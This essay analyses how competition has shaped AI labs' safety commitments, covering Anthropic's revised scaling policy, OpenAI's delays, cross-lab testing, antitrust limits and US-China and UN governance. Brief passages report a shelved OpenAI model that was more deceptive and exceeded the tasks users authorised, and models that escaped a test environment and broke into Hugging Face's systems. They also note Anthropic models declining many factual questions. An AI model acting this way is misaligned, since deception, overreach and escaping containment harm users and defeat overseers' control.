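GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger. By March 2025, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, as long as Anthropic admitted the danger and pressed the US government to act.

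In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its general pledge to pause. One executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. In the new policy, Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stopped, developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

This is the clearest documentary evidence that competition has weakened a safety commitment, although Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. It gave up the promise because it expected reckless rivals, much as structural biologists rush their work for fear of competitors who may not exist.

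Anthropic has replaced specific safety commitments with a published safety roadmap and a risk report every three to six months, with outside review required in some cases. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz asks how far the company broke its word. The answer affects later promises too, because rivals and regulators will rely less on a commitment if they expect the company to withdraw it when it becomes hard to keep. Holden Karnofsky, who supported the change from inside Anthropic, thinks the specific commitments were a mistake and prefers ambitious goals.

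OpenAI's clause also drew criticism, Fortune (2025) reported. The Decoder noted that the clause appeared shortly after reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews. OpenAI may change or drop the clause, because it said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### How conditional promises hold or fail

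Suppose two companies each promise to keep strict safeguards as long as the other does. If both start with strict safeguards, neither has an excuse to relax them. But if both start with lax ones, they can stay lax without breaking their promises, since each can truthfully say that the other isn't keeping strict safeguards.

OpenAI's wording limits how far safeguards can fall. If two strict companies both adopted it, neither could relax first, because each would need the other to have released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. But a third company's release could allow both to relax. Suppose we rate safeguards in whole numbers from 1 to 10, and the two strict companies are at 9 when a newcomer releases a dangerous model at 4. A promise to match the weakest rival would let them fall to 4, while a promise to remain more protective than the newcomer would keep them at 5 or higher.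 Anthropic's commitment to copy affordable improvements has the opposite effect, because one company's progress can lead others to strengthen their safeguards.

A company that promises to match its rivals' caution also has to know how careful they are. Suppose all of Anthropic's competitors are careful and it has a 90 per cent chance of confirming this for each one. With two competitors, it has an 81 per cent chance of confirming it for both, and with five, the chance of confirming it for all of them falls to 59 per cent. A single secretive company could release Anthropic from its promise to match the rest, even if that company was careful. Companies that want rivals to keep such promises therefore have a reason to make their own safeguards easy to check.

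A company's argument that it adds little to the danger can also fail when several companies make it. If a reckless model creates a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe and each further model adds 2 percentage points, every later company can accurately call its own contribution small, but five of them would together double the danger. OpenAI's condition about overall risk would prevent this only if OpenAI also counted the risk that other companies were likely to add.

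These clauses may soon matter. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic said in a securities filing of 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated research, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. If a highly capable model is now imminent, Anthropic's duty to delay depends on whether it can show that no rival is close or that every close rival is careful, either of which would be hard to show.

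### Delays despite competition

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In a simple race to the bottom, no company would hold back a product it could sell. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

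OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company's new monitoring required about 20 per cent more computing power. A rival with the same chips and no such monitoring could do about a fifth more work. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

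These delays happened despite competition, but they may have had causes other than concern about catastrophe. OpenAI tightened its controls after its models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Governments can also cause delays. In June the Trump administration had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026).

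OpenAI also had a commercial reason to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, since few customers want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so it soon had a new model to sell. The episode is therefore only weak evidence that a company would hold back a model to prevent a rare catastrophe that mainly threatened other people.

Anthropic's decision on 30 November to delay pre-training its next model until at least January is harder to explain by customers' wishes. Pre-training is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the company said no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later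 models.

In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) described the decision as a pause in general releases instead. The difference affects what the company gives up, because pausing releases reduces its current revenue, while postponing training weakens its future position.

Anthropic and OpenAI were both slowing down. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes how the four biggest AI laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models that month. Anthropic may have found it easier to wait once it could see a rival waiting, as Fudenberg and Koh's model would predict, or both companies may have been responding to the same alarming results.

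### Competing to be safer

Rivalry can also raise safety standards. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top" in which companies copy each other's responsible practices to attract staff and customers. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of one of its practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates.

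One recent sequence of events fits his account. In autumn 2026 Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a comparable programme with METR and three other organisations. But Anthropic's example may not have been decisive. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies had signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight, and Amodei notes that the accord encouraged similar evaluations.

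Amodei admits that a leading company has more influence on its rivals' safety but also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's approach encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He considers this a bad trade because he thinks even the best current practices are inadequate. Someone who expected good practices to make AI safe enough could accept the extra speed. Both agree that a company can set an example without being in front, and this weakens the safety argument for trying to lead.

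### What rivals have shared

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield suggested four ways to encourage cooperation: correct harmful misconceptions about AI development, work together on shared research problems, open development to outside oversight, and reward high safety standards. The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI are an attempt at oversight, and Amodei's recruits are a modest reward for high safety standards. Companies have done less to correct misconceptions. OpenAI, for example, has invoked a race with China while complaining about regulation.

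Joint work on safety has developed slowly. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to develop safety practices and support research, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The members did not announce an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities until March 2025. In the meantime, the companies published and revised their own safety frameworks. Outsiders cannot easily judge how useful the exchanges are, because the members share the information confidentially.

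In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. Each relaxed some safeguards so the other could see how the underlying models behaved. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 model was at least as well aligned as its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse.

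Anthropic praised OpenAI's o3, which it would not have done if it had wanted only to embarrass its rival. But neither company shared its models' weights or training methods in the exchange, and tests designed for one company's models may not suit another's. The two companies also remained rivals. That August, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, accusing it of breaking the terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety tests.

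On 5 December 2026 the two companies issued a joint statement on cryptography. While testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the methods that protect the internet. They disclosed that the weaknesses existed but did not name the algorithms or explain how they had made the discovery. They said that the newer American post-quantum standards were unaffected and that they saw no immediate threat to the public. They had told the US government first. It briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was valid.

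Both companies still acted urgently while cooperating, and each brought forward its own switch to the newer standards to the first half of 2027. But cooperation was easy in this case, since both depend on secure communications and neither had to delay a product. They also had reason to expect that a third company would soon make such a discovery, because two had already done so separately.

### What competition law allows

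On 30 November OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a more demanding kind of cooperation. Developers would agree on limits to how far AI could exceed human abilities, and would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going beyond each limit. OpenAI still wants companies to compete, because it thinks competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. But according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a laboratory that holds back alone can fall behind its rivals, and common rules would reduce that disadvantage. OpenAI did not specify where the first limit should be or how a company would pass the check.

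A safety agreement between rival AI companies could break competition law. The US Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and anyone whose business they injure can sue for three times the loss. Good intentions are not a sufficient defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, although the society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings.

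Companies take less legal risk when they share test methods or warn each other about a vulnerability, because each remains free to decide what to build and when to sell it. A joint promise to delay a model removes some of that freedom, as the carmakers' agreements on pollution controls did. Companies that slow down independently after reading each other's essays have made no agreement that could be prosecuted.

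American antitrust law already makes some exceptions. Companies that register a joint research venture face ordinary rather than triple damages if they lose in court, and courts must weigh the venture's benefits. These rules help companies do safety research together but probably don't help them promise to stop training. The Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out voluntary, government-sponsored agreements for national defence. A temporary 2015 law also protected companies that exchanged information about cyber threats.

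In June 2023 Anthropic asked American regulators to explain which kinds of safety collaboration were lawful. That year Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in *Coordinated Pausing* that if a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer should pause, and other developers should pause related work. Alaga and Schuett considered relying on public pressure, an agreement between developers, a shared auditor or a legal requirement. A legal requirement would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because each company would be obeying the law rather than making a deal with its rivals.

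The leading companies now also want governments involved. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action by laboratories and government measures to control the pace of development. Without such measures, a broad antitrust exemption could protect companies that agreed to postpone an expensive safeguard. A narrower exemption could cover sharing test results and warnings of danger, and require a public authority to approve any joint delay and set its end date.

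### What outsiders can check

Companies still control much of the evidence about their own safety. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published review. METR could disclose any removals and whether its findings depended on the missing material. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

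In a related assessment, Anthropic withheld most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. Competition gives a company a reason to hide the evidence its rivals would need before trusting its restraint. Coe and Vaynman found a similar conflict between inspection and secrecy in relations between states.

The known cases are also a selective sample. The public heard about GPT-6.1 Astra because OpenAI held it back, but might never hear of a model that a company sold despite a failed test. The three frameworks are not independent evidence, since the companies hire each other's staff and respond to the same laws and accidents. Nobody can observe how long OpenAI would have tested its models if Anthropic and Google had not existed.

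The evaluators now working inside the companies could investigate part of that question by recording how long each model spends in safety testing and which problems remain at release, then checking whether either changes when a close rival announces a new model.

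## The United States, China and other governments since 2025

AI companies that want common limits on their work need governments to impose them. The two most influential governments initially described the task in opposite ways. On 23 July 2025 the Trump administration published *Winning the Race*, its AI action plan. Three days later the Chinese government released its Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai.

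### Two plans in one week

The American plan compares AI to the space race and makes global technological dominance the goal. The administration promised to remove regulations, speed up construction of data centres and power plants, and sell packages of American chips, models and software to friendly countries. It also promised to enforce chip export controls more strictly and to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. It planned to cooperate mainly with allies. The plan did include some safety work, such as government tests of leading models for national security risks and research on understanding and controlling AI systems.

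The Chinese plan has 13 points and puts the United Nations at the centre of AI governance. It favours common technical standards, shared methods of assessing safety, and help for developing countries that lack computing power. It sets no limit on how capable a model may be. At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably to be based in Shanghai, and warned that a few countries and companies might keep AI for themselves.

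Neither government's actions matched its plan very well. A week before the American plan appeared, Washington had agreed to let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China, three months after stopping them. In August 2025 it arranged to take 15 per cent of the revenue. In December Trump said Nvidia could also sell China the much more powerful H200, with the government taking 25 per cent. The Commerce Department's rule on case-by-case review followed in January 2026.

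In October 2025, China announced export controls on rare earths, under which officials would decide case by case whether foreign companies could use Chinese materials for advanced chips or for AI with possible military uses. Beijing suspended the rules after Trump and Xi met in South Korea later that month. In its latest five-year plan, Beijing also tells the country to "seize the commanding heights of science and technology development" (Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*).

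Each plan suits the position of the government that wrote it, because rules that spread technology offer a lot to the country behind and little to the leader. The Chinese plan does not propose a pause, so Beijing's support for global rules is little evidence of whether it would accept a limit on its own models. The plans therefore do not necessarily contradict the moratorium model by Roussel and colleagues, in which the leader is more willing to pause than the laggard.

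### Three meetings in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November. Their agreements on AI sat alongside refusals and new rivalry:

| Meeting | Agreed on AI | Refused or left out | Rivalry that continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, 14–15 May | To begin an official dialogue | Any mention of AI in the White House's list of results | American limits on chip exports |
| Washington, 23–25 September | A dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting AI incidents | New guardrails, which Trump thought might cost the United States its lead | American accusations that China was extracting the abilities of American models |
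| Shenzhen, 19 November | Human involvement in major military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury secretary | Global regulation of AI | Tighter American chip controls three days earlier |

Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, reports that the US and Chinese leaders agreed at their May meeting to start a dialogue on AI between their governments, the first since May 2024. Xiao is deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the meeting covers aircraft, beef, poultry and rare earths but not AI. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) concluded that strategic competition between the two countries had not changed.

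In September the two governments announced their results in nearly identical words, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. They differed over what to call the subject. Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, not just for systems far beyond human ability. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House said both sides had agreed to use his term, but the Chinese statement used "AI". The mismatch is a reason to check each government's account of what the other accepted, even though the name itself hardly matters.

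News reports that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on "minimum guardrails" for AI go back to an interview Trump gave to NBC. He said he and Xi thought it good to have at least minimum guardrails, but that they had not discussed a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The official Chinese account doesn't mention guardrails or confirm an agreement on them. On AI, Xiong reported only Xi's call for coordination and human control, and Trump's call for cooperation on super intelligence.

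The agreement on military AI has a similar weakness. The report of it comes from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who described it on American television the next day, and the Chinese account of the meeting doesn't mention it. Bessent also gave it two scopes, saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", AsiaOne reported. An air-defence system that shoots down a missile without waiting for an officer would break the first rule but probably not the second. Neither government has explained how the understanding will work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted nine days later in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

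Xi has accepted something similar before. In November 2024 he and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Extending that agreement to other major military operations would be significant, because armies have many more reasons to automate an air campaign than a nuclear launch, but Beijing would first have to confirm it.

### Bessent's exceptions and Xi's partnership

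Bessent gave the clearest official statement of the American position on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences and that their interests would not always coincide. He said they could warn each other of serious incidents, share good practices for testing advanced models before release, and keep human judgement in command of the technology. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted to show how two nations could reconcile competition with "the responsibilities of leadership".

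Competition is the default here, with a short list of exceptions. Bessent made the priorities plainer after Shenzhen, when he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He saw no conflict between keeping that lead and the understanding on military AI, which he said had nothing to do with competition. He is right that two countries can compete to build better models while both keep officers in charge of air strikes. But the two aims would conflict if automated forces won battles by reacting faster than any officer could, because keeping officers in charge would then slow a country's forces down.

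Xi puts cooperation first. In Shenzhen he described a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", in which the two countries would manage their differences and draw up an action plan. He had already called for shared governance rules and technical standards at the World AI Conference in July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). At the conference, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, Asia Times (2026) reported. China is cooperating with these countries, but the partnerships also help Chinese companies win customers from American ones.

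Some Chinese writers are franker about the rivalry. In Yicai Global's *Fiercer China-US AI Rivalry Calls for Closer Cooperation* (2026), Zhang Yue calls it unrealistic to expect either country to stop competing in advanced chips, frontier models or military technology. Zhang proposes "competitive red lines" around the most sensitive technologies, where strict restrictions would stay, and a list of subjects for cooperation, such as safety, basic science and technical standards. The list is longer than Bessent's, but the proposal is otherwise close to what he described. The official framings differ more than the arrangements that people on each side think they could get.

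Beijing has reacted badly, however, to proposals that openly combine the two approaches. In a September essay, Amodei called for slowing AI development with China's cooperation and for slowing China with chip controls. The Chinese foreign ministry replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). The state-run Global Times called the essay a Cold War playbook. People who want democracies to build a lead and then negotiate from it have to expect this reaction. Beijing still agreed to the dialogue less than two weeks later, though a dialogue requires much less of China than Amodei's proposal would.

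### Chips before and after Shenzhen

Export controls are the most consequential part of the competition because they restrict what the other side can build. The United States first imposed broad controls on advanced chips for China in October 2022. These controls originally applied to physical exports, so a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in a data centre in another country and train its model there. Measures of 16 November 2026 extended the controls to chips in overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers.

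The H200 remains the most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy with a licence. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because China was trying to build its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. Chinese commentators agree that China is trying to build its own industry, but they argue that further controls will only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency.

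Both views can be right at different times. Controls can hold a rival back for several years while giving it a strong reason to replace its supplier. If powerful AI arrives within those years, the controls will have preserved a lead when it mattered, but if it takes longer, the United States may lose both the Chinese market and its influence over China's chip supply.

The controls also affect the credibility of American promises. Washington has changed course on them several times since April 2025, most recently three days before a summit. Beijing cannot easily tell whether they are meant to protect security, raise money or serve as a bargaining chip. Washington might one day lift the controls in exchange for limits on China's models if it is willing to trade them, but not if they are purely for security. Neither government has publicly offered such an exchange.

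Analysts told CNA that the new restrictions would test a fragile détente (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026). The détente has survived them so far. Xi met Trump at the airport in Shenzhen, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012 (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Trump told him there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". The remark was friendly, but it also shows the weakness of the understanding, which depends on two leaders and is not written into a treaty.

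### What a promise to talk is worth

Lonergan argues that the September agreements are confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that rivals take to make themselves easier to understand and so reduce the risk of accidental escalation. In her view they are not arms control, because they do not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance between them, and they include no verification or enforcement.

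Such measures are useful even between countries that intend to keep competing. Suppose an AI agent built in one country breaks into a hospital network in the other. Officials there have to work out whether it is a malfunction, a crime or an attack by a foreign state, a problem Zhang also raises. A quick warning from the other government might stop them from retaliating against an accident. But a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident. A warning is more believable if it arrives before the victim notices anything, or includes technical details that investigators can check. Those details may also expose a company's weaknesses, a smaller version of the trade-off between inspection and secrecy in arms control.

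Berkowitz reported in September that nobody had made clear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Without a list of such incidents, a government can stay silent about an embarrassing one without breaking any promise.

Earlier channels between the United States and China have a mixed record. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, find that the two countries can sustain talks on shared risks when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them. Their main model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which officers discuss dangerous encounters at sea and in the air. It has lasted, but China cancelled the talks in August 2022 in protest at the US House Speaker's visit to Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024. In February 2023, after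 American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Beijing has withdrawn contact when relations were bad, which is when an incident channel would be needed most.

Opinions differ about how much this matters. Before the September summit, Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University thought a formal agreement might be "near impossible" but also unnecessary, since the leaders only had to create political space by acknowledging that AI endangered both countries. After the summit, analysts saw no breakthrough but valued the working groups, which could keep disputes from escalating, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group suggested in Shenzhen that the two sides might build trust by starting with easy subjects such as farm trade, and thought AI and chips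 were much harder.

Agreeing to talk reveals little about either side's intentions, because a government gives up almost nothing by doing so. Suppose American officials think China is equally likely to want restraint or a race. A Chinese government that wanted restraint would certainly accept an incident channel, and one that wanted to race would accept it perhaps nine times in ten. If China accepts, the officials should raise their estimate that it wants restraint from 50 per cent to 1/(1 + 0.9), or about 53 per cent. Suppose they had instead proposed a limit on training that a government wanting restraint would certainly accept, but that one wanting to race would accept only one time in five. Acceptance would then raise the estimate to 1/(1 + 0.2), or about 83 per cent. Chinese officials can reason the same way about American intentions.

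Neither country has accepted a limit of that kind. Nobody can yet say how well they keep the promises they have made, because the channel is new and the promises are vague. The dialogue's next exchange was due in November. Bessent said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, but the Chinese account of that meeting does not describe a session or an exchange of testing methods. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where their remaining business is mostly tariffs and a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027.

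The talks have not visibly reduced either country's sense of urgency. The United States tightened its chip controls while preparing for a summit, and Bessent told American laboratories to stay ahead while praising an agreement with China. We should expect this from a dialogue that does not slow the race. Only an agreement that did slow it could show whether safety work would slow too.

### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

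Britain takes over the G20 presidency for 2027 and wants to use it to seek a broader agreement on AI. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon start improving itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office set out the idea in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The proposed Manchester Compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

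The bargain seems to be that countries with leading AI companies would accept oversight and disclosure, and all countries would share the benefits. Most G20 members have no company that could build the most advanced models, so they would give up little by accepting these obligations and might gain from the benefits. The United States and China would carry most of the obligations, and Trump had rejected global regulation eleven days before Burnham spoke. G20 declarations need every member's agreement, and the United States won't sign firm language, so Britain will probably have to choose between insisting on it and settling for something vaguer.

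Britain has both championed and rejected international declarations on AI. In November 2023 it persuaded the United States, China and 26 other signatories to endorse the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised serious risks from frontier AI but imposed no binding obligations to address them. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but Britain and the United States refused. The British government complained that the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Other countries may make the same complaint to Burnham if the compact remains only a set of principles.

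A parliamentary committee had called in September for a British law on AI. Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A government that waits for other countries before regulating its own companies is letting cooperation delay something it could do alone. There may be good reasons to wait, since separate national rules can conflict and companies can move. Burnham also plans to chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, which suggests he doesn't intend to leave AI to diplomats. But if the G20 talks drag on, Britain could end up without the compact or a domestic law.

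### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. They had been discussing the subject for 13 years. Experts have two years to draft a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

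The governments got this far by leaving open the hardest question, whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Supporters of a treaty got a much shorter timetable and a mandate to write rules, while opponents can still argue in 2028 that the rules should be voluntary. If the experts finish on time, it will have taken governments fifteen years to get from deciding to discuss these weapons to having a text they could adopt.

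Part of the delay is procedural. The conference meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and decides by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. The UN General Assembly, which decides by majority, voted 166 to 3 in December 2024 for a resolution calling for further talks on autonomous weapons. Most governments were ready to move faster than the Geneva process allowed.

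Delay has also made the task harder, and the diplomats have lost most of the advantage of starting early. Standards bodies find it easier to agree before companies have products to protect. Similarly, few armies had autonomous weapons to protect from regulation in 2013. Since then, the war in Ukraine has led both sides to develop drones that can steer themselves to a target after losing contact with the operator.

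Governments negotiating over autonomous weapons may still have been right to keep seeking consensus. When talks on anti-personnel landmines stalled under the same convention in 1996, Canada invited willing governments to negotiate separately, and they signed a ban fourteen months later. More than 160 countries eventually joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not, and in 2025 five European countries close to Russia decided to leave. A quick ban on autonomous weapons would probably attract similar members, again without the United States, Russia and China. It might still be worth having, since the landmine ban led to the destruction of millions of mines and made the weapon harder to defend in public. But when a danger comes mainly from the most powerful states, a treaty without them leaves most of it in place, and so far they have agreed to negotiate only by consensus, which is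 slower.
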